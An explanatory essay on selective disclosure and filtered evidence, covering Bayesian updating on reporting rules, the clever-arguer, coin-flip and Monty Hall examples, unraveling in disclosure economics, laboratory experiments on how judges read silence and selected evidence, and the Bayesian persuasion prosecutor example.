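# How selective disclosure by an informed party shapes others' independent judgement

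## What selective disclosure is and how a judge should read it

Selective disclosure means showing other people part of what one knows and leaving them to draw their own conclusions. It happens in job references, sales brochures, courtrooms, medical consultations and newspapers, and it doesn't require anyone to say anything false. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied it, largely in separate literatures, but the basic problem is the same in each. A person can reason carefully from true statements and still be led to a particular conclusion by which statements were chosen.

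A manager must decide whether to renew a supplier's contract. Over two years she has collected forty documents, including delivery records, invoices, emails and a few letters of complaint. She gives twelve of them, all genuine, to a colleague and asks for an independent opinion. She doesn't tell him what she thinks, because she doesn't want to influence him. He spends an afternoon reading them and recommends renewal. How much his opinion is worth depends heavily on how she chose the twelve documents, and he may not have thought to ask.

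The *informed party*, here the manager, holds the evidence and decides what others see. The *judge*, here the colleague, must reach a verdict from what the informed party shows. Economists call them the sender and the receiver. The *pool* is all the evidence the informed party could have shown, here the forty documents. The *reporting rule* is the procedure that determines which items in the pool the judge sees.

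A procedure for choosing what to disclose need not be deliberate. The manager might have picked the twelve most flattering documents on purpose, drawn twelve at random, or printed whatever came up first when she searched her inbox for the supplier's name. Each of these is a reporting rule, and the judge must account for whichever one the manager used, whatever her motives.

*Curation* is any shaping of what others see, and there are several ways to do it with true statements alone:

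- The manager can leave the complaints out and hand over a thinner folder. This is *concealment*: showing fewer items than one could.
- If the colleague has asked for twelve documents, she can give him the best twelve. This is *selection*, filling the available space with chosen items from a larger pool. The folder is exactly as full as he expected, so he sees no gap.
- She can put the good delivery record on top, highlight two sentences in it, and leave the complaints at the back. She could do this with all forty documents and omit nothing.
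- She can add a covering note explaining that the late deliveries in spring coincided with a port strike. The note is *context*, meaning background, interpretation or further facts that help a judge read the evidence. It may be true and useful, and it also settles how the colleague will read a column of dates before he has looked at it.

A narrower term, "filtered evidence", is common on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. GreaterWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines it as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. This definition covers the flattering dozen but not the inbox search, which could slant the folder just as badly without anyone aiming at a conclusion.

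### Two things "independent" can mean

When the manager asks for an independent opinion, she might want the colleague not to defer to her conclusion. She protects that kind of independence by keeping her own view to herself, as she does in the example.

She might also want the people she consults to make different errors, so that she can learn something from their agreement. Keeping her own view quiet doesn't make their errors differ. Suppose she gives three colleagues copies of the same folder, and each works through it alone, without knowing what she or the others think. If the folder lacks the letters of complaint, none of the three sees them, and three recommendations to renew are barely better than one as a guide to what those letters would have revealed. A colleague who asked the warehouse for its own delivery log would introduce errors from a different source, even if he had a fair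 idea of what his boss hoped to hear.

Curation is easy to miss because it can leave the first kind of independence intact. The colleague really did make up his own mind.

### Calibration and Bayes' rule

We can say that curated evidence has misled a judge only if we have some idea of what the judge should have believed. One standard is *calibration*, the match between how confident a judge says he is and how often he is right. A judge who says he is "80 per cent sure" on a hundred occasions is well calibrated if he is right on about eighty of them. Good judgement takes more than calibration. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Still, a judge whose confidence regularly exceeds his accuracy has misread some of his evidence.

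The standard account of how to read evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 3:1 in favour of a hypothesis correspond to a probability of 3/4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the judge's odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are his odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a sealed box has an even chance of containing a diamond, and 60 per cent of boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp, against 20 per cent of empty ones. If a judge looks at the box and finds a blue stamp, the likelihood ratio is 3, and his probability for the diamond should rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

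In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" who inspects the box in the judge's place and whose job is to sell it. By law he can't say anything false, but he can leave out things he knows. He points out the blue stamp, then another sign that is more common on boxes with diamonds, then another. Each sign is real evidence. But if the judge multiplies his odds by the full likelihood ratio for each sign, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make him believe anything.

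Under what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, a rational judge must use everything he knows and may not discard a true and relevant fact because he dislikes its source. Yudkowsky cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the same demand. The judge can meet it and still allow for selective disclosure, because what he knows includes the fact that this particular person chose to mention this particular sign.

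### Three heads in ten flips

Yudkowsky's simpler case makes the difference easy to calculate. A coin lands heads with a probability of either 2/3 or 1/3, and the prior odds are 1:1. Somebody flips it ten times out of the judge's sight, then truthfully reports only that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The judge has to work out the probability that the coin is biased towards heads.

Yudkowsky answers that it could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, quantifies two of the possibilities.

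In the first, the speaker picked flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand and would have reported them however they landed. The probabilities of the report are then simply the probabilities of three heads:

heads-biased coin: 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27

tails-biased coin: 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

The likelihood ratio is 8:1, and the probability of a heads-biased coin is 8/9, or about 0.89. The judge can treat the three flips as if he had watched them.

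In the second, the speaker reports every head and nothing else. The judge can now work out the other seven flips as well, since any head among them would have been in the report. They all came up tails:

heads-biased coin: (2/3)³ × (1/3)⁷ = 8/59,049

tails-biased coin: (1/3)³ × (2/3)⁷ = 128/59,049

The odds are 8:128, or 1:16, so the probability that the coin is heads-biased is 1/17, about 0.06. The judge should now be fairly sure of the opposite conclusion, even though the speaker used exactly the same words.

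A third reporting rule is closer to what a persuader would do. The speaker looks through the results and names three heads, picked at random from however many there are. Under this rule, each of the 120 possible sets of three flips out of ten is equally likely to be reported. The judge therefore learns only that the ten flips included at least three heads, and the particular numbers 4, 6 and 9 add nothing to that.

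With the heads-biased coin, the chances of no heads, one head and two heads are 1, 20 and 180 parts in 59,049. Together that makes 201, which leaves 58,848 parts for three heads or more. With the tails-biased coin, the corresponding figures are 1,024, 5,120 and 11,520, which add up to 17,664 and leave 41,385. So:

heads-biased coin: 58,848/59,049 ≈ 0.997

tails-biased coin: 41,385/59,049 ≈ 0.701

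(Strictly, one should divide both by 120 to get the chance of this exact trio, but the division cancels.) The ratio is about 1.42:1, so the probability of a heads-biased coin is about 0.59. Even the tails-biased coin yields at least three heads about 70% of the time, so finding three is easy. With a hundred flips, either coin would almost certainly yield three heads, and the report would provide almost no evidence about which coin was used.

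Under this third rule, the speaker's failure to produce three heads would be far more informative than her success. If she stays silent when she can't find them, the odds that the coin is heads-biased are 201:17,664, and the judge should put the probability at about 0.01. By contrast, if a speaker had resolved to name three heads only if all ten flips landed heads, her naming them would give the judge odds of 1,024:1 in favour of a heads-biased coin.

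A judge who assumes the wrong rule can be miscalibrated even when nobody lies to him and his arithmetic is correct. Suppose he always assumes the first rule while his informants follow the third. Each time he hears about three heads, he says he is 89 per cent sure, but he is right about 59 per cent of the time.

Davis argues that a reporting rule never misleads a Bayesian who knows it, but can badly mislead one who is mistaken about it. His extreme case is a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. In ten thousand flips it will still land tails about a hundred times. If the judge wrongly trusts a speaker to be impartial, the speaker can use those tails to persuade him that the coin nearly always lands tails.

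### Updating on the report

A judge should update on the fact that a report was made, not only on the fact reported. The best-known illustration is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that a single prize is equally likely to be behind any of them. She picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 2, and there is nothing behind it. Should she switch to door 3?

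Suppose a contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2, which is empty. Yudkowsky points out that whether she should switch to door 3 depends on how the host decides what to open, even though she sees the same empty door in every case. If she uses only the fact that door 2 is empty, doors 1 and 3 look equally good. But suppose the host always opens an empty door that she did not pick, and flips a coin when there are two. He would then open door 2 half the time if the prize is behind door 1, and every time if it is behind door 3. The odds are therefore 1:2, and switching wins with probability 2/3. If he opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, the odds stay at 1:1. If he opens a door only when her first pick was right, she should certainly stay with door 1.

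Even a small preference by the host changes the odds. Suppose he must open an empty door and opens door 2 whenever he can. If he opens door 2, the odds between the two closed doors are 1:1, and if he opens door 3, the prize must be behind door 2. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) makes the general point that when the prize is placed at random, a contestant who considers only that the opened door is empty will get the wrong probability in at least one of the two cases. She can ignore the host's preferences only if she commits in advance. *Monty Hall Problem Revisited Once More* (2019) explains that a contestant who must announce her decision before the host opens a door wins by switching with probability 2/3, whatever his habits. That figure is an average over the doors he might open, and it can be wrong for the one he actually opens.

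A judge can safely take a reported fact at face value, updating on the fact alone, exactly when the report was equally probable in every possible state of the world in which that fact holds. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern discuss it in *Updating Probabilities*.

The first coin speaker meets this condition because she is certain to report heads on flips 4, 6 and 9 whenever they occur. The speaker who picks three heads at random does not meet it. If those three flips were the only heads, she had to name them, but if all ten flips were heads, she had only a 1 in 120 chance of naming those three. Her report is therefore more likely to come from a sequence with few heads than from one with many, which lowers the figure from 0.89 to 0.59. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather rarely.

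### The need for a protocol

Much of this goes back to a 1985 paper on conditional probability by the statistician Glenn Shafer. In *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, Shafer (2021) restates its claim that updating on a piece of news is legitimate only if a *protocol* had already identified that news as one of the things one might learn. A protocol sets out, step by step, what the judge could find out and when. When the news comes from another person, a reporting rule serves as the protocol.

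Shafer came to the idea through Thomas Bayes's essay, as he recounts in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016). The difficult case is one where the event of interest is settled first, and we then hear about something else without knowing how the first event turned out. In Shafer's view, Bayes's argument for updating works there only if we judge that our hearing the news was independent of the uncertainties we are trying to resolve. Selective disclosure puts that judgement in doubt, because the informed party has usually looked at the evidence before deciding what to say.

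Ignoring the protocol can have absurd results. Shafer works through an example in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992). A prisoner called Art knows that one of three inmates will be executed and the other two released. He gives himself, Bob and Carl each a 1/3 chance of execution. The guard may not tell Art his own fate, but agrees to name one prisoner who will be released, and names Carl. If Art simply rules Carl out, his own chance of execution rises to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. So asking the question would worsen Art's prospects whatever the answer, which can't be right. If Art instead assumes that the guard would flip a fair coin to choose between Bob and Carl when both were to be released, his chance of execution stays at 1/3 and Bob's rises to 2/3.

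Shafer warns that a judge who conditions on whatever information comes along is open to paradox, and perhaps to manipulation by the people supplying it. The clever arguer's customer is in that position.

Shafer expects a Bayesian to reply that one should condition on everything, including the fact that one learned it. He accepts this but thinks it concedes his point, because it requires a probability model of the entire process by which news arrives, and often nobody can supply one. Art, for example, may have no idea how the guard chooses between names. In the 1992 paper Shafer is somewhat more relaxed. He says an ordinary Bayesian argument can still persuade if the choice of information was not systematically biased, but admits that he can't make this requirement precise without bringing back the missing protocol. The calculations above are only as reliable as the judge's knowledge of the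 reporting rule, and outside puzzles the judge often has to guess that rule.

The rule includes when the informed party stops. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky describes how a judge's confidence should move while the clever arguer talks. It starts at 0.5 and rises with each point, because each one rules out the possibility that the arguer had nothing more to offer. It drops sharply when he says "therefore", because the judge then knows there are no further points. Another commenter, "g", adds a test case. If lightning kills the arguer just after he has announced his conclusion and before he has given any reasons, the judge should stay at about 0.5. The arguer didn't choose to stop there, so the judge can't infer anything from the missing reasons.

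The colleague with the folder can reason in the same way. Suppose all twelve documents are favourable, and consider a mediocre supplier for whom only twenty of the forty are. If the manager drew twelve at random, the chance that all would be favourable is about one in 44,000, so the folder is strong evidence that the supplier is not mediocre. If she picked the best twelve, they would all be favourable even for the mediocre supplier. The colleague could study the documents closely and still not learn how she chose them, so he would do better to ask her, and to ask how many she left out.

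Selection alone doesn't justify throwing out evidence. Yudkowsky warns against using it as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument, since a blue stamp is still evidence of a diamond even when a salesman points to it. How much a judge should discount selected evidence depends partly on what he has already heard. Someone who knows a dispute well has probably heard the best arguments for his own side, so a one-sided case against it gives him no reason to assume that his side has further support he hasn't seen. A newcomer who has heard only one side is in a much weaker position, which is one reason courts hear advocates for both sides.

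## Withholding checkable facts and choosing among them

A speaker who promised to name three heads if she could gives the judge a strong clue by staying silent. Under certain conditions, the same inference can lead an informed party to reveal everything. Suppose a seller knows the quality of her product, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. She has a certificate that proves the quality, which she can't forge but doesn't have to show. Buyers know she has it, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

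If buyers draw no conclusion from silence, they expect a silent seller's product to be of average quality, 2.5. A seller with a 3 or a 4 does better by showing her certificate. Once buyers realise this, they know that a silent seller has a 1 or a 2, and they expect 1.5. Now the seller with a 2 wants to show her certificate as well. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so buyers treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

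Economists call this *unraveling*. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) trace it to several papers from around 1980, including Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). The result is appealing for a regulator because it suggests that sellers will disclose facts without being forced to, if the facts are easy to prove and buyers are suspicious of silence.

### Why unraveling stops short

If showing the certificate costs more than 1, a seller with a 2 would rather let buyers assume she has a 1 than pay to prove otherwise.

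The seller might also have nothing to show, an explanation that Farina and Leccese credit to Dye (1985), among others. Suppose only half of all sellers have a certificate, whatever their quality, and buyers can't tell which half. Sellers who can prove a 3 or a 4 still do so, but those with a certified 1 or 2 can hide among the sellers without certificates. Out of every eight sellers, four have no certificate and an average quality of 2.5, one is hiding a 1 and one is hiding a 2. The average quality of these six silent sellers is 13/6, or about 2.17, so a seller with a certified 2 is better off saying nothing, even though the buyers reason correctly. Similarly, if the manager may never have received a delivery record for March, the colleague with the folder can't treat its absence as a sign that March went badly.

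Finally, judges may be too trusting. If 70 per cent of buyers take silence to mean 2.5 and the rest assume the worst, a 1, buyers expect 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.05 on average, so the seller with a 2 stays quiet.

When sellers stay silent because disclosure is costly or because they have no certificate to show, buyers learn less than they could, but their beliefs about silent sellers are right on average. If sellers can stay silent because buyers trust them, those buyers end up with false beliefs about them.

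### How people read silence

Voluntary disclosure is incomplete in practice. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) mention restaurants that didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, and universities that publicised only the rankings in which they did well. Any of the explanations above could account for this, so Jin, Luca and Martin designed a laboratory game in which disclosure costs nothing and the informed party always has a certificate to show.

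The 2018 revision of their working paper describes 324 people, mostly undergraduates, who played in pairs for 45 rounds. In each round a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it only to the informed party, who could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The judge then guessed the number. Informed parties earned more when the guess was higher, and judges earned more when it was closer to the truth. Reporting was free, and judges knew that the informed party always had a number to report. In theory, every informed party with a 2 or higher should therefore report it, and judges should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing.

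Informed parties reported more than 90 per cent of the 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of the 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of the 2s and 11 per cent of the 1s. Hiding a 2 was usually the right decision. When players got no feedback between rounds, judges who heard nothing guessed 2.24 on average if everyone kept the same role throughout and 2.28 if players switched roles at random, so an informed party with a 2 did slightly better by hiding it.

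The judges' mistake is more fairly measured against the numbers that informed parties hid than against the theoretical guess of 1, since parties who stayed silent often did have a 2. In the role-switching group without feedback, the hidden numbers averaged 1.80, according to the online appendix by Jin and colleagues, so judges guessed too high by about half a unit.

The judges' stated beliefs suggest why. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked how often informed parties had reported each number. The judges' average estimate for 2s ranged from 27 to 32 per cent across groups, well below the true rate. They underestimated the reporting of 3s too, so they thought silence concealed more 2s and 3s than it did. Informed parties' beliefs about judges were much more accurate. In the fixed-role group without feedback, they thought the average guess after silence was 2.27, which was almost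 exactly right. The same difference appeared among people who had played both roles. Jin and colleagues suggest that the judge's job may be harder because he has to imagine what the other player would have done with each possible number.

Other explanations account less well for the over-guessing. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten for one extra decision, judges still lost about the same share of their potential earnings. Caution about risk could justify guessing only slightly higher. In an example in the appendix, the best guess rises from 1.62 for someone indifferent to risk to 1.67 for someone moderately averse to it. Judges might also guess high out of kindness to the other player. To test this, Jin and colleagues had 26 students guess once more with a computer in the other role, so that no one else's pay depended on the answer. The average guess rose slightly instead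 of falling, though the change wasn't statistically significant and the group was small. The over-guessing seems reliable. It was 0.45 units among 212 students at New York University, and it also appeared in a version with ten secret numbers.

Feedback helped. In one group, players learned the secret number after every round, and over-guessing had almost disappeared by the last fifteen rounds. Showing players how often everyone in the session had reported each number reduced it much more slowly. Jin and colleagues, who published the study in 2021, therefore concluded only that many judges are not sceptical enough about silence "in the absence of repeated feedback". Someone like the colleague usually gets no repeated feedback, and may never find out what was in the other twenty-eight documents.

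In an experiment by Farina and Leccese, judges did not become more sceptical when an informed party could disclose one fact and withhold another. The informed party had either one secret number or two, and with two she could report either or both. In both cases, judges' guesses about a hidden number stayed close to 3, the average of the five possibilities. But informed parties with two numbers expected judges to be more sceptical of a missing one, and said so when asked. They disclosed 33.4 per cent of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5 per cent when they had only one number. Judges therefore got more information because informed parties had overestimated their scepticism.

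### Choosing from a larger pool

In these games a judge can see that something is missing, but the colleague who asked for twelve documents and got twelve can't see whether anything was held back. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies his situation using a model based on Milgrom's. An informed party knows the truth and holds N pieces of evidence, of which she can show the judge up to K. Each piece is genuine but imperfect, and is more likely to look good when the truth is good. The judge knows N and K and wants to estimate the truth accurately. The informed party wants his estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth is.

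If K equals N, she can slant the evidence only by concealment. If N is larger than K, she can also do so by selection, as the manager could with N = 40 and K = 12.

Farina and colleagues focus on an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which the informed party is *fully selective*, meaning she always shows her K best items. She may leave out items of the very lowest value, since the judge will assume the worst about any gap. The judge assumes that nothing she left out is better than the worst item she showed. The model has other equilibria, including one where the informed party shows nothing because the judge would take any disclosure as a bad sign. Farina and colleagues exclude these by assuming that better evidence always raises the judge's estimate. In their experiment, average guesses fitted this assumption in 90 per cent of the comparisons they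 could make.

Their experiment uses an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. Each urn contains balls with four letters on them:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The informed party sees the colour of the urn and draws N balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. She wants the judge to think the urn is red, so an A is the best ball she can draw. Suppose she may show one ball and shows an A.

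If she drew only one ball, the probability of an A is 0.45 with the red urn and 0.10 with the yellow, so the probability that the urn is red after an A is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82.

If she drew ten and is fully selective, she will show an A whenever she has one. The judge has learned only that the ten balls included at least one A:

red urn: 1 − 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.997

yellow urn: 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.651

The probability of red is now 0.997/(0.997 + 0.651), or about 0.60. With a pool of fifty, an informed party with the yellow urn has at least one A 99.5 per cent of the time, so the same genuine ball leaves the judge's probability of red at 0.50, where it began.

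### Why a larger pool can help at first

A larger pool has two opposing effects on what a judge can learn, so judges should not always want the pool to be small.

When the informed party has more items to choose from, she can find a good one more easily even if the truth is bad, so good items are weaker evidence. Farina and colleagues call this the imitation effect. Weak items become stronger evidence that the truth is bad, which they call the revelation effect. If she has drawn only one ball and shows a B, the probability of red is 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, so the judge should lean slightly towards red. If she has drawn ten and the best is a B, she drew no A, which would happen about once in 400 tries with a red urn but about one time in three with a yellow one. The probability of red is then below 0.01.

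The revelation effect can win for a while, as it does when the informed party may show three balls. The following figures are for a fully selective party who shows three As:

| Balls drawn | Chance of at least three As, red urn | Chance of at least three As, yellow urn | Probability of red after three As |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 89% | 0.53 |

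With three draws, three As are nearly conclusive evidence of a red urn, but even a red urn seldom produces them, so the judge usually has to interpret a mix of letters. He learns much more when the holder makes ten draws, because the holder of a red urn can nearly always find three As and the holder of a yellow one rarely can. Whether or not he sees three As is then informative. By fifty draws, almost every holder can find three, so seeing them barely helps him identify the urn.

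Farina and colleagues measure *informativeness* as the correlation between the true colour and the judge's estimate. It is 0 when the estimate is unrelated to the colour and 1 when the judge always knows the colour. When the informed party can show three balls, they predict that informativeness rises from 0.70 with a pool of three to 0.85 with a pool of ten, then falls to 0.24 with a pool of fifty. When the party can show only one, they predict that it falls at each step, from 0.48 to 0.45 to 0.05.

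The eventual collapse happens for any fixed K if evidence can take only finitely many values and every value is possible whatever the truth is. Even if the truth is bad, a sufficiently large pool is almost certain to contain K items of the best kind. When the informed party shows those items, the judge can't tell from them whether the truth is good or bad.

This result depends on evidence having a top grade. If two students of different ability each get fifty chances at an A, both will probably have one to show. Farina and colleagues cite theoretical work on evidence that varies continuously, where a larger pool can, under some conditions, keep helping the judge indefinitely. For example, a runner's best time over fifty races can still distinguish her from a slower runner, because there is always a faster time to aim for.

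### What 414 students did

Farina and colleagues recruited 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University in 2023. Each student was either an informed party or a judge for all thirty rounds, with a new partner every round. In the six versions of the game, the informed party could show either one ball or three, from a pool of exactly that size, ten balls or fifty. Judges knew these numbers. They stated the probability that the urn was red, and accuracy improved their chance of winning money. After each round, both players saw the colour of the urn and all the balls in the pool.

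The results below come from the last fifteen rounds, when players had had time to learn. The "ideal judge" is a hypothetical judge who knows how the informed parties in that version of the game behaved on average and draws the right conclusion from each message. The predictions differ slightly from those above because Farina and colleagues recalculated them for the urns and balls that actually came up. Over-optimism is how far real judges' estimates exceeded the ideal judge's, in points out of 100.

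| Balls she could show (K) | Pool (N) | Share of K shown | Informativeness: predicted | Informativeness: ideal judge | Informativeness: real judges | Over-optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
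| 3 | 50 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

When informed parties could show every ball they had, they held back about a third of them. When they had more balls than they could show, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, because they had enough good ones to choose from. If an A scores 4 and a D scores 1, balls picked at random would average 2.5. The balls shown by informed parties who could show one out of ten averaged 3.63. So a judge who checked only whether he had received as many balls as the rules allowed would have found the smallest shortfall in the versions where selection was heaviest.

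Judges made some allowance for this. After seeing one A, they put the probability of red at 0.82 on average when the pool held one ball and at 0.64 when it held fifty.

Not all of the difference between 0.64 and 0.50 was the judges' mistake. An A carries no information only if it comes from a fully selective party. Only 24 per cent of the students were fully selective in all of the last fifteen rounds, though 56 per cent were so at least four times out of five. An A from a student in the fifty-ball version therefore still carried some information, and a well-calibrated judge would have gone above 0.50.

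The ideal judge is a fairer standard, because he responds to what informed parties actually did. By that standard, real judges in this version were about 10 points too optimistic on average across all the messages they saw. Farina and colleagues also compared messages with the same grades across versions. When informed parties could show one ball, judges' estimates were 17 points lower with a pool of fifty than with a pool of one, but they should have been about 26 points lower. The judges understood that the evidence was selected and corrected for roughly two-thirds of the effect.

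Judges made errors of similar size when evidence was concealed and when it was selected. If the informed party could have shown every ball and showed none, judges overestimated the probability of red by 10 points in the one-ball version and 15 in the three-ball version. When she showed as many balls as she was allowed, chosen from a larger pool, they overestimated it by 5 to 12 points. But where concealment was the main problem, judges encountered it only about a third of the time, while in the other versions nearly every message was selected, so selection caused more error overall. Farina and colleagues can account for this pattern by assuming that some judges reason correctly and others take what they see at face value, an error known as selection neglect.

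Unlike most people, these judges knew the size of the pool and saw its full contents after every round. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, regular feedback nearly eliminated over-guessing, but these judges were still over-optimistic after fifteen rounds. One possible reason is that judges in the Jin experiment guessed a secret number, so they could see exactly how far off they were once they learned it. A judge who says 64 per cent and then learns that the urn is red can't tell whether he should have said 50.

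### People who avoided misleading the judge

In the table, with a pool of fifty balls and one to show, informativeness should have been 0.06, but an ideal judge could have achieved 0.38. Informed parties revealed much more than their interests required.

Farina and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort informed parties into three groups by how their messages differed from fully selective ones when the urn was red and when it was yellow. In every version of the game, the largest group was close to fully selective. A smaller group showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they avoided this and often showed their worst. Farina and colleagues call these people "deception averse". They couldn't lie, since every ball was real, but they seemed unwilling to mislead through their choice of which balls to show.

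In the version with three balls from a pool of fifty, 17 per cent of informed parties were in this group. An ideal judge dealing only with them would have achieved an informativeness of 0.90, compared with 0.48 with the selective majority. These informed parties earned less as a result, averaging 51 points per round against the majority's 65. The label "deception averse" is an inference about motive, and the experiment recorded only behaviour. But carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the behaviour depended so consistently on the colour of the urn.

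Real judges got little benefit from this candour. In that same version, an ideal judge would have reached 0.39, but the real judges reached 0.15, below the 0.22 predicted for fully selective informed parties. A judge who can't tell candid people from selective ones has to interpret the same three As the same way, whoever shows them.

### What disclosure rules would change

The usual legal response to concealment is to require disclosure. In this game, a mandate would require the informed party to show exactly K balls. If the pool is larger than K, this would achieve almost nothing, because informed parties already show K balls and could still choose which ones.

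When K equals N, a mandate does change behaviour, but it also stops people from withholding misleading evidence. A deception-averse person who draws an A from a yellow urn will often hide it, which helps move the judge towards the truth. Under a mandate she would have to show the A and mislead him. Farina and colleagues estimate that full disclosure would slightly reduce what an ideal judge could learn, from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three.

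Real judges might still gain, since they interpret unselected evidence better than silence. Farina and colleagues simulated the one-ball version to estimate the net effect. They modelled 55 per cent of informed parties as selective, 18 per cent as deception averse and 27 per cent as something in between, and gave the simulated judges errors like those of the real ones. Without a mandate, informativeness was 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the data. Adding a mandate left it at 0.32 if judges went on responding to each message as before. If the mandate also led judges to interpret each ball correctly on average, informativeness rose to 0.34. Even this gain is small, and it would shrink if more informed parties were deception averse.

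Selection is harder to regulate than withholding, because it leaves no visible gap. To prove it, an investigator would have to audit how the informed party chose which facts to report, or collect enough of her reports to show that chance couldn't explain the slant.

Farina and colleagues consider some indirect approaches, such as a recruiter specifying which parts of their work history candidates must describe instead of letting them pick. This effectively shrinks the pool they choose from, and whether it helps depends on how large the pool was. When informed parties could show three balls, an ideal judge learned far more from a pool of ten than from a pool of fifty, but also more from a pool of ten than from a pool of three.

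The recruiter could instead ask for two letters of recommendation rather than one. In the model, a larger K always helps the judge, and Farina and colleagues say that their experiment agrees. Their results clearly support this for a pool of ten, but less so for a pool of fifty, where an informed party showing three balls still has plenty of choice. With fifty balls, going from one ball shown to three barely changed what an ideal judge could learn. Real judges did worse with three (0.15) than with one (0.23), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

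Asking for more facts helps only if the judge has time to read them. If he doesn't, a regulator can require a standard summary of all the facts, such as the nutrition panel on a food packet or a credit rating for a bond. The seller then has less freedom to choose which facts stand out. But a summary discards detail, and someone has to check that it is accurate.

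## Evidence designed in advance to move a decision

The colleague with the folder should ask how his manager chose the twelve documents, but even a complete and honest answer doesn't always protect him. Sometimes an informed party can decide what evidence to create, or how she will report it, before anyone has seen a result. If she announces that choice and can't go back on it, she has made an *advance commitment*. The judge then knows the reporting rule exactly and can work out what every report means, but she can still steer his decision.

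*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows when someone can move a decision by designing the evidence in advance, and how to do it best. Its example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a court.

### The prosecutor's test

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the court know this. The court wants to reach the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so it convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5. By assumption, it also convicts at exactly 0.5, where it has no preference. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

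Unlike the seller with a certificate, the prosecutor doesn't start out knowing the truth about any defendant. He designs an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The court sees the design, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

If he doesn't investigate, the court acquits everyone. If he chooses a perfect test, it convicts the 30 who are guilty. His best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones. This test flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and the court convicts all 60.

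The figure of 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule. The prior odds of guilt are 3:7. The test always flags a guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7, so the likelihood ratio is 7:3 and the posterior odds are 1:1, just enough to convict. If the test flagged half of the innocent defendants instead, the flagged group would contain 30 guilty people and 35 innocent ones, the probability of guilt would be 0.46, and the court would acquit them all. If the test missed one guilty defendant, the prosecutor would also have to flag one fewer innocent person to keep the flagged group half guilty, and would lose two convictions.

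| | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The court knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. It still convicts 60 per cent of defendants, because acquitting those the test flagged would not make its verdicts any more accurate. It gets 70 out of 100 verdicts right, the same number as if it had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone.

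### Better beliefs, no better verdicts

The court is perfectly calibrated. It gives each flagged defendant a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and half of them are. It correctly gives the other 40 no chance of being guilty.

The test even makes the court's beliefs more accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent), where lower is better. The court's score falls from 0.21 before the test, when it gives everyone a 0.3 probability of guilt, to 0.15 afterwards. But the court becomes certain only about the 40 people it was going to acquit anyway. For the other 60, the test raises the probability of guilt just enough to change the verdict. A well-calibrated judge can therefore still be moved by evidence designed to reach his threshold for action.

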